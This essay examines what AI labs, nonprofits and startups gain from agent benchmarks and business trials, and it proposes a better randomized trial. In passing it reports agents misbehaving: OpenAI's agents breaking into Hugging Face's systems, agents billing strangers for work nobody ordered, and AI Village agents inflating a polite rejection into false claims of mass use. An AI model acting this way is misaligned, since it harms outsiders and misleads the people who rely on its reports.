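Anthropic let its own model run a shop and reported that the model sold metal cubes at a loss. OpenAI built a test of office work, then announced the "AGI era" without publishing its new model's score on that test. Such choices affect which experiments take place and which results the public hears about, so it helps to know what each organization stood to gain.

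### Who runs the tests

AI laboratories have the most direct interest in a good result, because a test that shows a model doing paid work also advertises the model. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both published unflattering results. OpenAI's first GDPval ranking placed a competitor's model first, and OpenAI released 220 of the tasks so that others could repeat the test. Anthropic described in detail the mistakes its AI agent made while running a shop, although the instructions it published left out how much money the agent started with.

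Nonprofits don't sell models, but they need donors and public attention. The Center for AI Safety gains if people take the risks of AI seriously, and Sage, the nonprofit behind the AI Village, gains if people find its agents worth watching. This could tempt either of them to make agents look more capable than they are. The Remote Labor Index shows little sign of such exaggeration. Its first top score was 2.5%, and the Center for AI Safety later reported that its automated judge had accepted far too much work. But most of the projects are private, so outsiders can't check individual verdicts.

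Startups such as Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs need publicity. Newspapers will cover an agent that hires shop staff, but probably not a careful comparison of twenty identical vending machines, so a startup has a reason to prefer the shop even if it would learn more from the machines. Andon Labs also works with Anthropic on Project Vend while running contests between Anthropic's models and their competitors. OpenAI's model came first in its December contest, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism. Andon Labs published every shop's sales and losses but not the cost of inference. Bottleneck Labs published that cost and also admitted that its bank's card system had been broken from the start.

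Scale AI and Mercor sell data and expert work to the laboratories whose models they test, so they share Surge AI's interest in hard tests with low scores. The data company Snorkel AI promotes GDPval+, an extended set of tasks that adds the longer, multi-draft work OpenAI had said GDPval lacked. Data sellers may also benefit when scores rise, if the models improved by training on data like theirs, but a higher score is then weaker evidence of how well the models do other kinds of work.

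### Reasons to run a test and reasons to avoid one

When OpenAI introduced GDPval, it said it wanted to communicate progress openly and to base discussion of AI's future on evidence instead of guesswork. It also used the test to improve its product, training an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval. The company invited customers to contribute to a later round. Customers who contribute tasks also show OpenAI what kinds of work they might pay to have done, though OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason.

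The same announcement shows the value of a test as publicity. It described the models as roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, and noted that these figures left out human oversight. In the accompanying paper, GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper once someone had reviewed its work and redone the failures. Only the 100-fold figure is likely to appear in a sales presentation, though both are accurate for what they measure.

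OpenAI increasingly needs evidence that its models finish jobs. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that customers should look at the price per task instead. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), the reasoning is that an expensive model that gets a job right the first time can cost less than a cheap one that needs many attempts. Customers can accept this argument only if they know roughly how often the model gets the job right.

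Internal tests can also give a company early warning of problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's internal use of Astra shaped the safeguards for the public release. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding-agent tasks from its own work, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the previous model.

Harm to outsiders is the best-documented reason for caution. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI paused development afterwards, and OpenAI says it then imposed strict controls on training and evaluations. An incident like this makes later tests slower and more expensive, even those that would have been harmless.

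The other reasons for avoiding tests are mostly outsiders' inferences, though liability is a plausible one. When an agent bills strangers for work they never ordered, the company running it has to deal with the complaints. Bottleneck Labs could void its invoices and move on, but OpenAI would be a far more attractive target for a lawsuit. This may partly explain why small companies run most of the live trials, although they also gain more from the publicity.

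Fear of embarrassment doesn't always stop AI companies from publishing their agents' failures. Anthropic published an account of Project Vend, in which its agent gave away stock from a vending machine. But that failure was funny, and few customers would cancel a contract over it. A company might be less willing to publish a trial in which its agent gave bad tax advice to a hundred families, because accountants are among its potential customers.

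A laboratory might also worry about alarming people over their jobs. In its GDPval announcement, OpenAI assured readers that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks and that it wanted to keep everyone on AI's "up elevator". This suggests it expected some alarm, but it published the test anyway. OpenAI's handling of Astra is also evidence against the idea that companies hide what their models can do. It announced that Astra had reached the highest risk level in its own cybersecurity rules and published how well the model could break into software. A company could still be more secretive about a commercial skill, such as trading, that loses its value once competitors have it.

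### The missing GDPval score

At the Astra launch in September 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, and Fried reports that Brockman left users to decide. TechRepublic called the missing GDPval score an odd omission, since GDPval is the company's test closest to its charter's definition of AGI. techtrenches.dev found no score in the system card either.

The omission looks different next to OpenAI's other launches:

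| Date | Model launched | GDPval result OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% wins or ties |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% wins or ties |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No rate of its own; a rating of 1,748 on Artificial Analysis' version |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | A gain of 6.2 points on a new test, GDPval v2 |

OpenAI had therefore stopped reporting its own rate two months before anyone at the company welcomed the AGI era. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave only Artificial Analysis' rating, which compares models with each other. Claude Fable 5 was slightly ahead on that rating, with 1,760. In September, OpenAI stopped reporting this rating too.

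The change in July has plausible innocent explanations. Scores had begun to flatten. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for the new model and 83.0% for the one before, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 82.3%. Differences this small are hard to interpret when graders agree only 71% of the time. The test is also slow, because scoring one model takes 1,980 comparisons of over an hour each. That is roughly 2,000 hours of expert grading, or about a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI had announced in 2025 that later versions would be more interactive, so it may have decided to use the graders' time on a replacement. It has also retired some safety tests because recent models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer tell them apart.

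However, saturation is a weak excuse for leaving a score out of an advertisement. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI boasted that the model "saturates" a mathematics test at 98% and a puzzle test at 99.9%. It could have advertised a GDPval rate of 95% in the same way. Patwardhan and colleagues had also presented the lack of an upper limit as an advantage of measuring win rates, but this is true only if the testers keep replacing the human work with something better, since no model can win more than 100% of its comparisons against a fixed set.

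The main strategic explanation is that Astra's score was disappointing. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra was about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of GDPval. Its ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

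This gives 44% for a difference of −45, so a judge comparing the two models' work would prefer the older, cheaper model 56% of the time. The disadvantage is small, but it would have been awkward in a launch that promised a "step change in professional work".

The GDPval result doesn't show that Astra was worse at office work in general. On a longer test with multi-week projects and thousands of files, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol, which corresponds to a 63% win rate. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's on that test, but its presentation was worse, and GDPval's graders are known to reward good layout. Astra also averaged only 24 turns on GDPval tasks, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early.

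OpenAI also published some unflattering results. The launch page included an index from Artificial Analysis on which Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, and an academic test on which Astra trailed by almost eight points.

Financial incentives are a weaker explanation. Until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were set to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. techtrenches.dev reports that an amended contract removed this link, and that in June OpenAI confidentially filed to sell shares. The filing gave OpenAI a reason to make an impressive claim, and the amendment removed Microsoft's reason to ask for proof. But neither the filing nor the amendment explains why OpenAI would leave out a good score if it had one.

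The innocent and strategic explanations are probably both partly right. Retiring an aging, expensive test is enough to explain what OpenAI reported in July. For September, ordinary selective reporting seems more likely, because Artificial Analysis' rating would have been easy to include and OpenAI had included one in July. OpenAI may not have had the rating in time, but it did have the same company's index score on launch day. It could settle most of the question by publishing GPT-6 Astra's result on the original test.

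OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GDPval v2, a new version of GDPval that appeared on November 17, as an internal test based on long projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest among the models OpenAI tested, 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. Both the announcement and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* report only the gain, not the scores themselves. A rise from 10% to 16.2% would mean that the model still failed most of the projects, while a rise from 80% to 86.2% would mean that it had eliminated nearly a third of its failures.

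In late November, no OpenAI model was among the top fifteen entries in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses the original GDPval tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first. OpenAI's models may well be better at long projects than at the shorter tasks, as the September results suggest. But because GDPval v2 is internal, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this explains the difference in results or whether the new test happens to suit the company's models.

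### Why sell access to a capable agent?

A skeptic can argue from what AI companies do instead of from these scores. If an agent could do paid work on its own, its developer would use it that way and keep the profits. The developer gets new models before anyone else, pays only the cost of running them, and doesn't have to tell competitors what the models can do. At Claude Fable 5.2's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, an attempt at a freelance project is worth about $261 on average, and running the model should cost Anthropic less than it costs a customer. Yet Anthropic sells access to anyone who wants it. The skeptic concludes that the agent isn't worth much without a person to find clients, check the work and fix mistakes.

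One reply is that an AI laboratory would earn more by specializing in selling access to its models than by doing the work itself. The workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, or $68 billion per occupation on average. If a laboratory could collect 1% of the total by selling access to everyone, it would have $30 billion in revenue. To earn as much from a single average occupation, it would have to do about 44% of the work in it. It would also have to learn how to find customers and handle complaints in that trade, which companies already in the trade know how to do.

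Computing power is also scarce, and a laboratory can't sell what it uses for its own business. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for enough computing to draft a contract, and sells the draft to a client for $300. The laboratory could produce the same draft, but without a reputation or licensed lawyers it might get only $80 for it. The laboratory earns more by selling access to the law firm, even though the agent is equally capable in both cases.

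AI companies that compete with their customers also risk losing them. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes praise from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and from the trading firm Jane Street. If OpenAI opened a law practice or a trading desk, these companies would be paying a competitor and could switch to Anthropic or Google. Laboratories still enter their customers' markets to some extent. OpenAI now offers a version of its model configured for lawyers, which may compete with some of its customers' products, but it does not practice law itself.

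The need for capital is a less convincing reply, because OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, could afford to lease a shop. Licensing is a bigger obstacle. Law, medicine and brokerage each have their own rules, which vary between countries and often require a qualified person to take responsibility.

These replies show that a laboratory could sensibly sell access to a very capable agent, so the skeptic's argument does not prove that agents are weak. It works better against the stronger claim that an agent can run a business in any trade without supervision. Such an agent could learn the trade, hire the licensed staff and win the customers by itself. Specialization would hardly matter, and a laboratory would have much less reason to leave the profits to others. Laboratories mostly do leave them to others, which is some evidence that no agent can do this yet.

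If the argument is right, laboratories will also use their own agents wherever the obstacles are small. AI research is the obvious case, since a laboratory already has the experts, the computers and a use for the results. Laboratories do use agents for AI research on a large scale.

### What laboratories report about their own staff

When an AI company's researchers give work to an agent, the company bears the cost of the agent's failures and benefits from its successes. The company's internal use of agents is therefore a field test with its own money at stake, but it happens in private.

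The simplest figures measure how much people use the agents. In April 2026, OpenAI said that more than 85% of its staff used its coding agent, Codex, every week. In July, it reported that its staff's use of agents, measured in tokens, had grown about 22-fold in six months, and that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and that low base explains part of the growth.

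OpenAI itself warned that such figures don't measure research progress. Tokens are an especially poor measure of output, because some models use far more of them than others for the same result. In Artificial Analysis' September tests, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra had the same score, but Fable used 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra used 27,000. A company that switched from Fable to Astra could use two-thirds fewer tokens while its staff got as much done.

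A more concrete example comes from OpenAI's finance department, which used Codex on a real job with a deadline. The team used it to review 24,771 US K-1 tax forms, a total of 71,637 pages, and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. To know how much of the two weeks to credit to the agent, we would need to know whether the team had the same number of forms and people in both years, and how many errors got through.

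The three leading laboratories have also published figures on how much research their agents do, but each measures something different. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, counting only the tasks that people chose to hand over. Anthropic estimated in September, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Google DeepMind looked at the pace of progress and found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

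These reports can all be true. If agents took over a share of a fixed amount of work and did it instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed, the greatest possible speed-up would be:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work)

For a share of 26%, the formula gives 1.35, so research would go at most 35% faster. Time spent supervising agents would reduce that gain. If experiments also have to wait for computers, faster coding might hardly speed up research. But the formula leaves out useful work that nobody would have done without agents, such as testing twenty ideas instead of two.

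Google's report is more credible than most in one respect, because a company that wants to impress investors has little reason to announce that AI isn't speeding it up, though it might want to reassure governments. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or they may rest on different standards. Outsiders can't tell, because they can't see which tasks the staff gave to AI, who decided a task was complete, or how much a person had to correct.

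### Tests that outsiders can check

Publishing the tasks is the easiest way to let others check a result. Artificial Analysis could discover that Astra did poorly on GDPval only because OpenAI had released 220 tasks a year earlier. But a laboratory can train its models on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, and then the scores no longer mean much.

An outside organization that keeps its tasks private avoids this problem. It also doesn't need permission to test a released model, so the laboratory can't suppress a bad result. The cost is manageable. On the Remote Labor Index, a limit of $150 for each of 240 projects caps the inference bill for one model at $36,000, and judging takes about 137 hours. That is less than a typical software engineer costs in a year. But an outsider can't use this method on unreleased models or on work done inside the company.

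Even an independent test needs careful reading when a company reports the results. OpenAI gave Claude Fable 5's score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, as 40.5% in July and 48.7% in September. In November it compared GPT-6.2 Astra's score on all 122 tasks with Claude Fable 5.2's score on 113. IBTimes UK explains that the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had done some of the work. Readers can notice such differences because people outside OpenAI run and publish the test, which isn't the case for "Management Consulting Tasks (Internal)", another entry in OpenAI's July results.

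Pre-registration would help prevent selective publication. Medical researchers register a trial before it begins, stating what they will measure and when they will stop, so that a disappointing result can't go unreported. An AI company could similarly name the tests it will report for its next few models, whatever the scores. It could still retire a test, but it would have to say so before seeing the new model's result.

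To test the agents it uses internally, a laboratory could randomly assign each of a few hundred upcoming research tasks to a researcher with an agent or a researcher without one. An outside auditor could see the tasks and logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the differences in time and quality between the two groups. The laboratory would probably have to pay the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, as in financial auditing. Researchers who value their coding agents as highly as OpenAI's researchers do may also not want to work without them.

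## What the results say about general capability

AI models have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, yet models of the same generation lost money on all fifteen shops in Make Me a Million-Bench. Most people would have guessed that running a shop was easier. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, was already puzzled by this mismatch in early 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that models were in some sense becoming more capable very fast, but couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

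The shops' losses count against the claim that AI is close to human level if the shops failed because the models lack some general ability, but count much less if the cause was a three-day limit or customers' distrust of an unknown website.

### Explanations for the mismatch

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write AI as Normal Technology, think today's agents lack judgment. They and their colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original researchers reviewed the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped these because of poor or synthetic data. An agent makes much the same mistake when it stops selling a good product after two slow days.

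Two papers are thin evidence, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If models lack judgment, they seem to be acquiring it.

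Agents may also be bad at learning on the job. Kozobarich, who follows the AI Village as an outside observer, describes the problem in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory, and when the memory gets too long, the agent summarizes it. This process keeps the conclusions but often loses the doubts and reasoning behind them. Agents also have to relearn lessons they wrote down because they don't read their notes. Losing the reasoning matters less for a proof, because anyone who forgets why a step holds can check it again. But if a shop agent has noted that customers dislike blue mugs, it can't easily find out later whether that came from forty customers or one.

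Ethan Mollick attributes the results to uneven AI ability. In One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it nearly meets this definition but is still much worse than people at some tasks. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not noticed any of them itself. Mollick's definition covers only computer tasks, which are just one part of most jobs, so a model could fully meet it and still run a shop badly.

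One likely reason ability is uneven is that laboratories can train a model most easily on tasks where a computer can check its answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this is possible. A shop's profit is also easy to check, but it arrives slowly and depends on luck, so a model can't learn much from any one sale.

If training explains the gaps, labs might use simulated markets to make agents better at running shops without making them better at managing staff. If agents instead lack a general skill, acquiring it should improve many kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index somewhat supports the second explanation. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, mostly in work that no program can reliably grade, although better tools account for part of the rise.

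Poor test conditions could make agents look worse than they are. Brand and Burnham suspect that this happened in APEX-Agents, the test of banking, consulting and legal work. Its agents have to manage 79 tools, many of which repackage ordinary Python functions that the models probably know better in their original form. Brand and Burnham expect that agents would score higher with a plain coding tool. They may be right, but a different scaffold doesn't always help. In CEO-Bench, both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their makers' coding tools than with the researchers' simple tools.

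Finally, some obstacles have little to do with intelligence. In the AI Village's 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, and the rules kept them from contacting strangers. Even a very clever person would have struggled to raise money under those conditions. But Kozobarich notes that the agents chose to put more effort into proving that their donation links were genuine than into reaching donors.

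An agent can also destroy trust through bad judgment. In another Village project, agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful, then exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, until they were telling other organizations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people. Anyone who checked with Heifer would have had good reason never to trust the agents again.

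### What fifteen losses show

Three days is very little time for a new business. A person might spend that long choosing a name and building a website, and having no profit by then wouldn't show that they were incapable. The live contests had no human comparison group, so we don't know how many people would have done better with the same money and rules. Andon Labs estimated what a strong human strategy could earn in its vending simulation, but that estimate doesn't apply to new web shops.

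The contest was also small. Suppose each business independently has the same chance *p* of making a profit. The chance that *n* businesses all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For fifteen failures, this gives about 18%. The agents' true success rate could therefore have been nearly one in five.

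However, the fifteen trials were not independent. Three models ran five shops each, so a habit such as Astra's reluctance to spend affected five results at once. All the shops also opened on the same day under the same rules. The more the trials have in common, the less each additional failure adds:

| Assumption | Number of independent trials | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every shop is a separate trial | 15 | 18% |
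| Each model's five shops succeed or fail together | 3 | 63% |
| A shared cause, such as the time limit, decides every result | 1 | 95% |

The truth probably lies between the first two rows. The last row is extreme, but it applies if 77 hours is too short for almost any business to recover its costs.

Even the 18% bound is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would make a profit under these rules. Suppose 5% of capable people would. A group of fifteen capable people would then all lose money 46% of the time, so agents as good as these people would often produce the result Andon Labs got. To show with 95% confidence that agents succeed less than 5% of the time, a tester would need 59 independent failures in a row. But if half of capable people would make a profit, fifteen failures would be strong evidence that the agents are worse.

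The agents' actions during the experiments are better evidence of their abilities than the final balance. Billing strangers for work they never ordered is a mistake in any market, however little time the agent has. So is ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove, as Mona did. But people who run businesses also make foolish purchases, and journalists are more likely to report such mistakes than the days on which Mona ordered sensibly. A fair comparison would require counting serious errors per month for both agents and human managers.

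### What a high score shows

Brand and Burnham argue that high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can replace whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained and come without the policies, strategy and history of a real company. They expect office work to change roughly as programming has, with people doing less of the work by hand and delegating more of it.

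The weak point in this argument is that delegation is also a task. If one agent could find out what a client wants and write the brief, and a second could do the work, together they might do most of a job. These benchmarks can't rule that out because people wrote the briefs. Some evidence suggests that agents are not yet good at managing one another. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots and approved most requests for leniency.

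High scores can also come from flaws in a test. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

The Remote Labor Index is especially easy to misread because it reports a percentage. Claude Fable 5's score of 16% in mid-2026 applies to the index's 240 projects, not to all jobs or all freelance work. The projects include little writing and no work that depends on talking to clients, so the share of all freelance work that AI could do may be lower or higher.

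The mix of projects in a test can greatly affect an agent's score. Suppose half the projects on a freelance market are writing and half are 3D modeling, and an agent can do 60% of the writing projects and 5% of the modeling projects. It can then do 32.5% of the market's projects, but it would score 10.5% on a test with nine modeling projects for every writing project.

The share of projects an agent can complete doesn't determine the share of jobs it could replace, which also depends on how its successes are spread across trades. If an agent could do 16% of every designer's projects, clients would still need designers for the rest, and someone would have to check which projects the agent had done properly. But if its successes were all in one trade, such as removing vocals from songs, people in that trade could lose most of their work while others lost none.

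Other tests of AI agents mostly measure programming. In *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched more than 10,000 examples from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 5.2 million people, had 8,622 examples, while management, which employs 11 million, had only 676. Per worker, computing had about 27 times as many examples as management. Running a shop is mostly management and sales, so a model could do very well on the usual benchmarks without being tested much on the skills a shop needs.

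### Comparing time horizons with freelance projects

The best-known measure of AI progress uses the time that people need for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is:

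chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^*b*)

The number *b* determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the time horizon, the agent's chance of success is 50% for any value of *b*. The time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

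In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the median project in the Remote Labor Index took professionals 11.5 hours. The average was 29 hours because a few projects were very long. With *b* set to 1, a 27-hour horizon implies a 70% chance of completing an 11.5-hour task. If the two measures were equivalent, a model with that horizon should therefore complete more than half of the projects, but the best score in November was 41.3%.

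The gap was much wider at the beginning of the year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A 12-hour horizon implies that it should complete about half of the freelance projects, but it completed 4.2%. Even a 5-hour horizon would give it a 30% chance on an 11.5-hour project, so the uncertainty in METR's estimate can't explain the difference.

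The type of task probably explains more. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while the freelance projects are mainly video, 3D models, design and audio. Models have been weaker at visual work than at text. METR also uses tasks that a program can grade, and it reports that agents perform substantially worse when someone judges the result as a whole.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. He cites differences between its tasks and real work that METR itself lists. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. A small shop, by contrast, has customers and competitors, $1,000 to spend, and no way to take back a bad email. Witkin goes too far, since a model that can debug a program for a day has abilities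 that are useful in many jobs. But these differences are a good reason not to predict a shop's profits from a time horizon.

An hour of human work also means different things in different tests. METR's professionals usually come to a task without any background, as a new employee would, while people who know a project can be much faster. This may explain much of the difference between METR's results and OpenAI's. OpenAI reported a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, which puts its agents' 50% horizon at around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The two results could be consistent if a newcomer would need ten times as long as an OpenAI researcher for the same task. Freelancers are in between, because they know their trade well but not the client.

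Many of the hours a freelance project takes may not make it harder for an AI. One project in the Remote Labor Index, which took the professional 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of it. Brand and Burnham think such projects are long because they have many small details. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so it might treat parts of the earbuds project as several shorter tasks.

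Even within software, how long a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AIs than tasks taking two minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

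The 50% criterion is also a problem because a business owner usually needs an agent to succeed much more than half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real work inside AI laboratories. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

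Naam's and OpenAI's figures suggest that length is not the main reason real tasks are hard. Agents fail one in five tasks that take about 16 minutes but complete 35% of those that take four to eight hours. An agent can fail a short task because the request is unclear or the system is unfamiliar, and may still complete a long one that is well defined.

A 50% success rate can also be more useful than it sounds. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. An owner who learned which tasks the model always completed could safely give it those tasks.

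Test dates further complicate the comparison. METR published its 27-hour figure ten days after the Remote Labor Index ranking of November 10, but the two may not cover the same model. METR has also changed its tasks, so the 12-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets. In March, according to METR (2026), none of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and by May it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The Center for AI Safety also gave agents more time and software during 2026.

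METR's measurements are more reliable for the rate of progress than for the exact horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis under different assumptions, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons changed much more. METR calculates human times only from successful attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Even so, METR has a human baseline, which the live business contests lack.

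### What customers' spending adds

People and companies spend heavily on AI agents, and they probably wouldn't keep doing so if the agents were useless. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September. That would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 a day.

These amounts overstate what OpenAI pays, because it runs its own models for less than the list price. The researchers also don't pay for their own use, so they have little reason to economize. Spending by outside customers is better evidence in this respect.

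But such spending reflects what people achieve with an agent's help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A researcher who catches these mistakes can get good value from an agent that would do harm if it worked unsupervised. High spending on agents is therefore consistent with the losses at the AI-run shops, where nobody checked the agents' work.

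*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, measured the value of assistance more directly. Participants had eight working hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The study does not show what Fable would have achieved alone, or how the participants would have done without any AI.

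### A better trial

A more informative business trial would randomly assign people and agents to run similar businesses, but nobody appears to have published one. It would need at least three groups: agents working alone, people working without AI, and people using AI as much as they like. The third group matters because a new founder today would probably use AI, so an agent that only beats people working without AI may not be worth hiring.

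The testers could draw up a list of business ideas and assign each idea to one business in every group. Otherwise one group might do better just because it happened to pick builders' permits instead of Christmas novelties. Choosing what to sell is an important skill, though, so some businesses in each group should be free to choose.

Every business would get the same capital, say $5,000, and run for six months, which is long enough to apply lessons from early advertising and see whether customers come back. The testers would open the necessary accounts for each business and record any help they gave later.

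Buyers shouldn't know which group a shop belongs to, since some would buy out of curiosity about AI and others would avoid it. Hiding the AI could be deceptive, so the testers could put the same notice on every website, saying that a person or an AI may be running the shop. This might reduce sales, but it would affect all groups equally.

A fourth group of businesses could help show how much distrust matters. An agent would make all the decisions, and a person would carry them out exactly and deal with customers under their own name. If these businesses did much better than the ones run by agents alone, people's distrust of AI would be a likely cause. If they also did badly, the agents' decisions would be the more likely problem.

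The accounts would have to include all costs. METR's method for this uses the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only at smaller budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR counted the dollar cost of human labor, inference and computing for experiments, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

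Counting the costs of labor and inference could change the result of a business trial. Bottleneck Labs paid about $400 to run each agent for 72 hours, a rate that would come to roughly $24,000 over six months. A person working ten hours a week at $40 an hour would cost about $10,400 over the same period. An agent that had to pay for its own inference from the $5,000 would run out of money in less than six weeks, even if it bought nothing else. Testers should therefore pay for labor and inference separately from the $5,000 during the trial, then subtract both when calculating profit.

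The trial would also have to be much larger than the existing contests. Suppose 30% of people's businesses and 10% of agents' businesses would be profitable after six months. The testers would need about 62 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Capital, wages and inference for the three main groups would cost around $3.7 million, not counting the assisted founders' AI use. That is a lot for a small company like Andon Labs, but it is about what six median OpenAI researchers' AI use would cost in a year at October's rate and list prices.

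Before the trial began, the testers would publish the main outcome, the end date and the conditions under which they would stop an agent that was harming people. The share of businesses that make a profit after all costs is a sensible main outcome, because one extremely profitable business could determine the average profit. An investor might care more about the average, so the testers should report that too, along with complaints, refunds and repeat orders. They would have to count every business, including any that its founder or agent abandoned.

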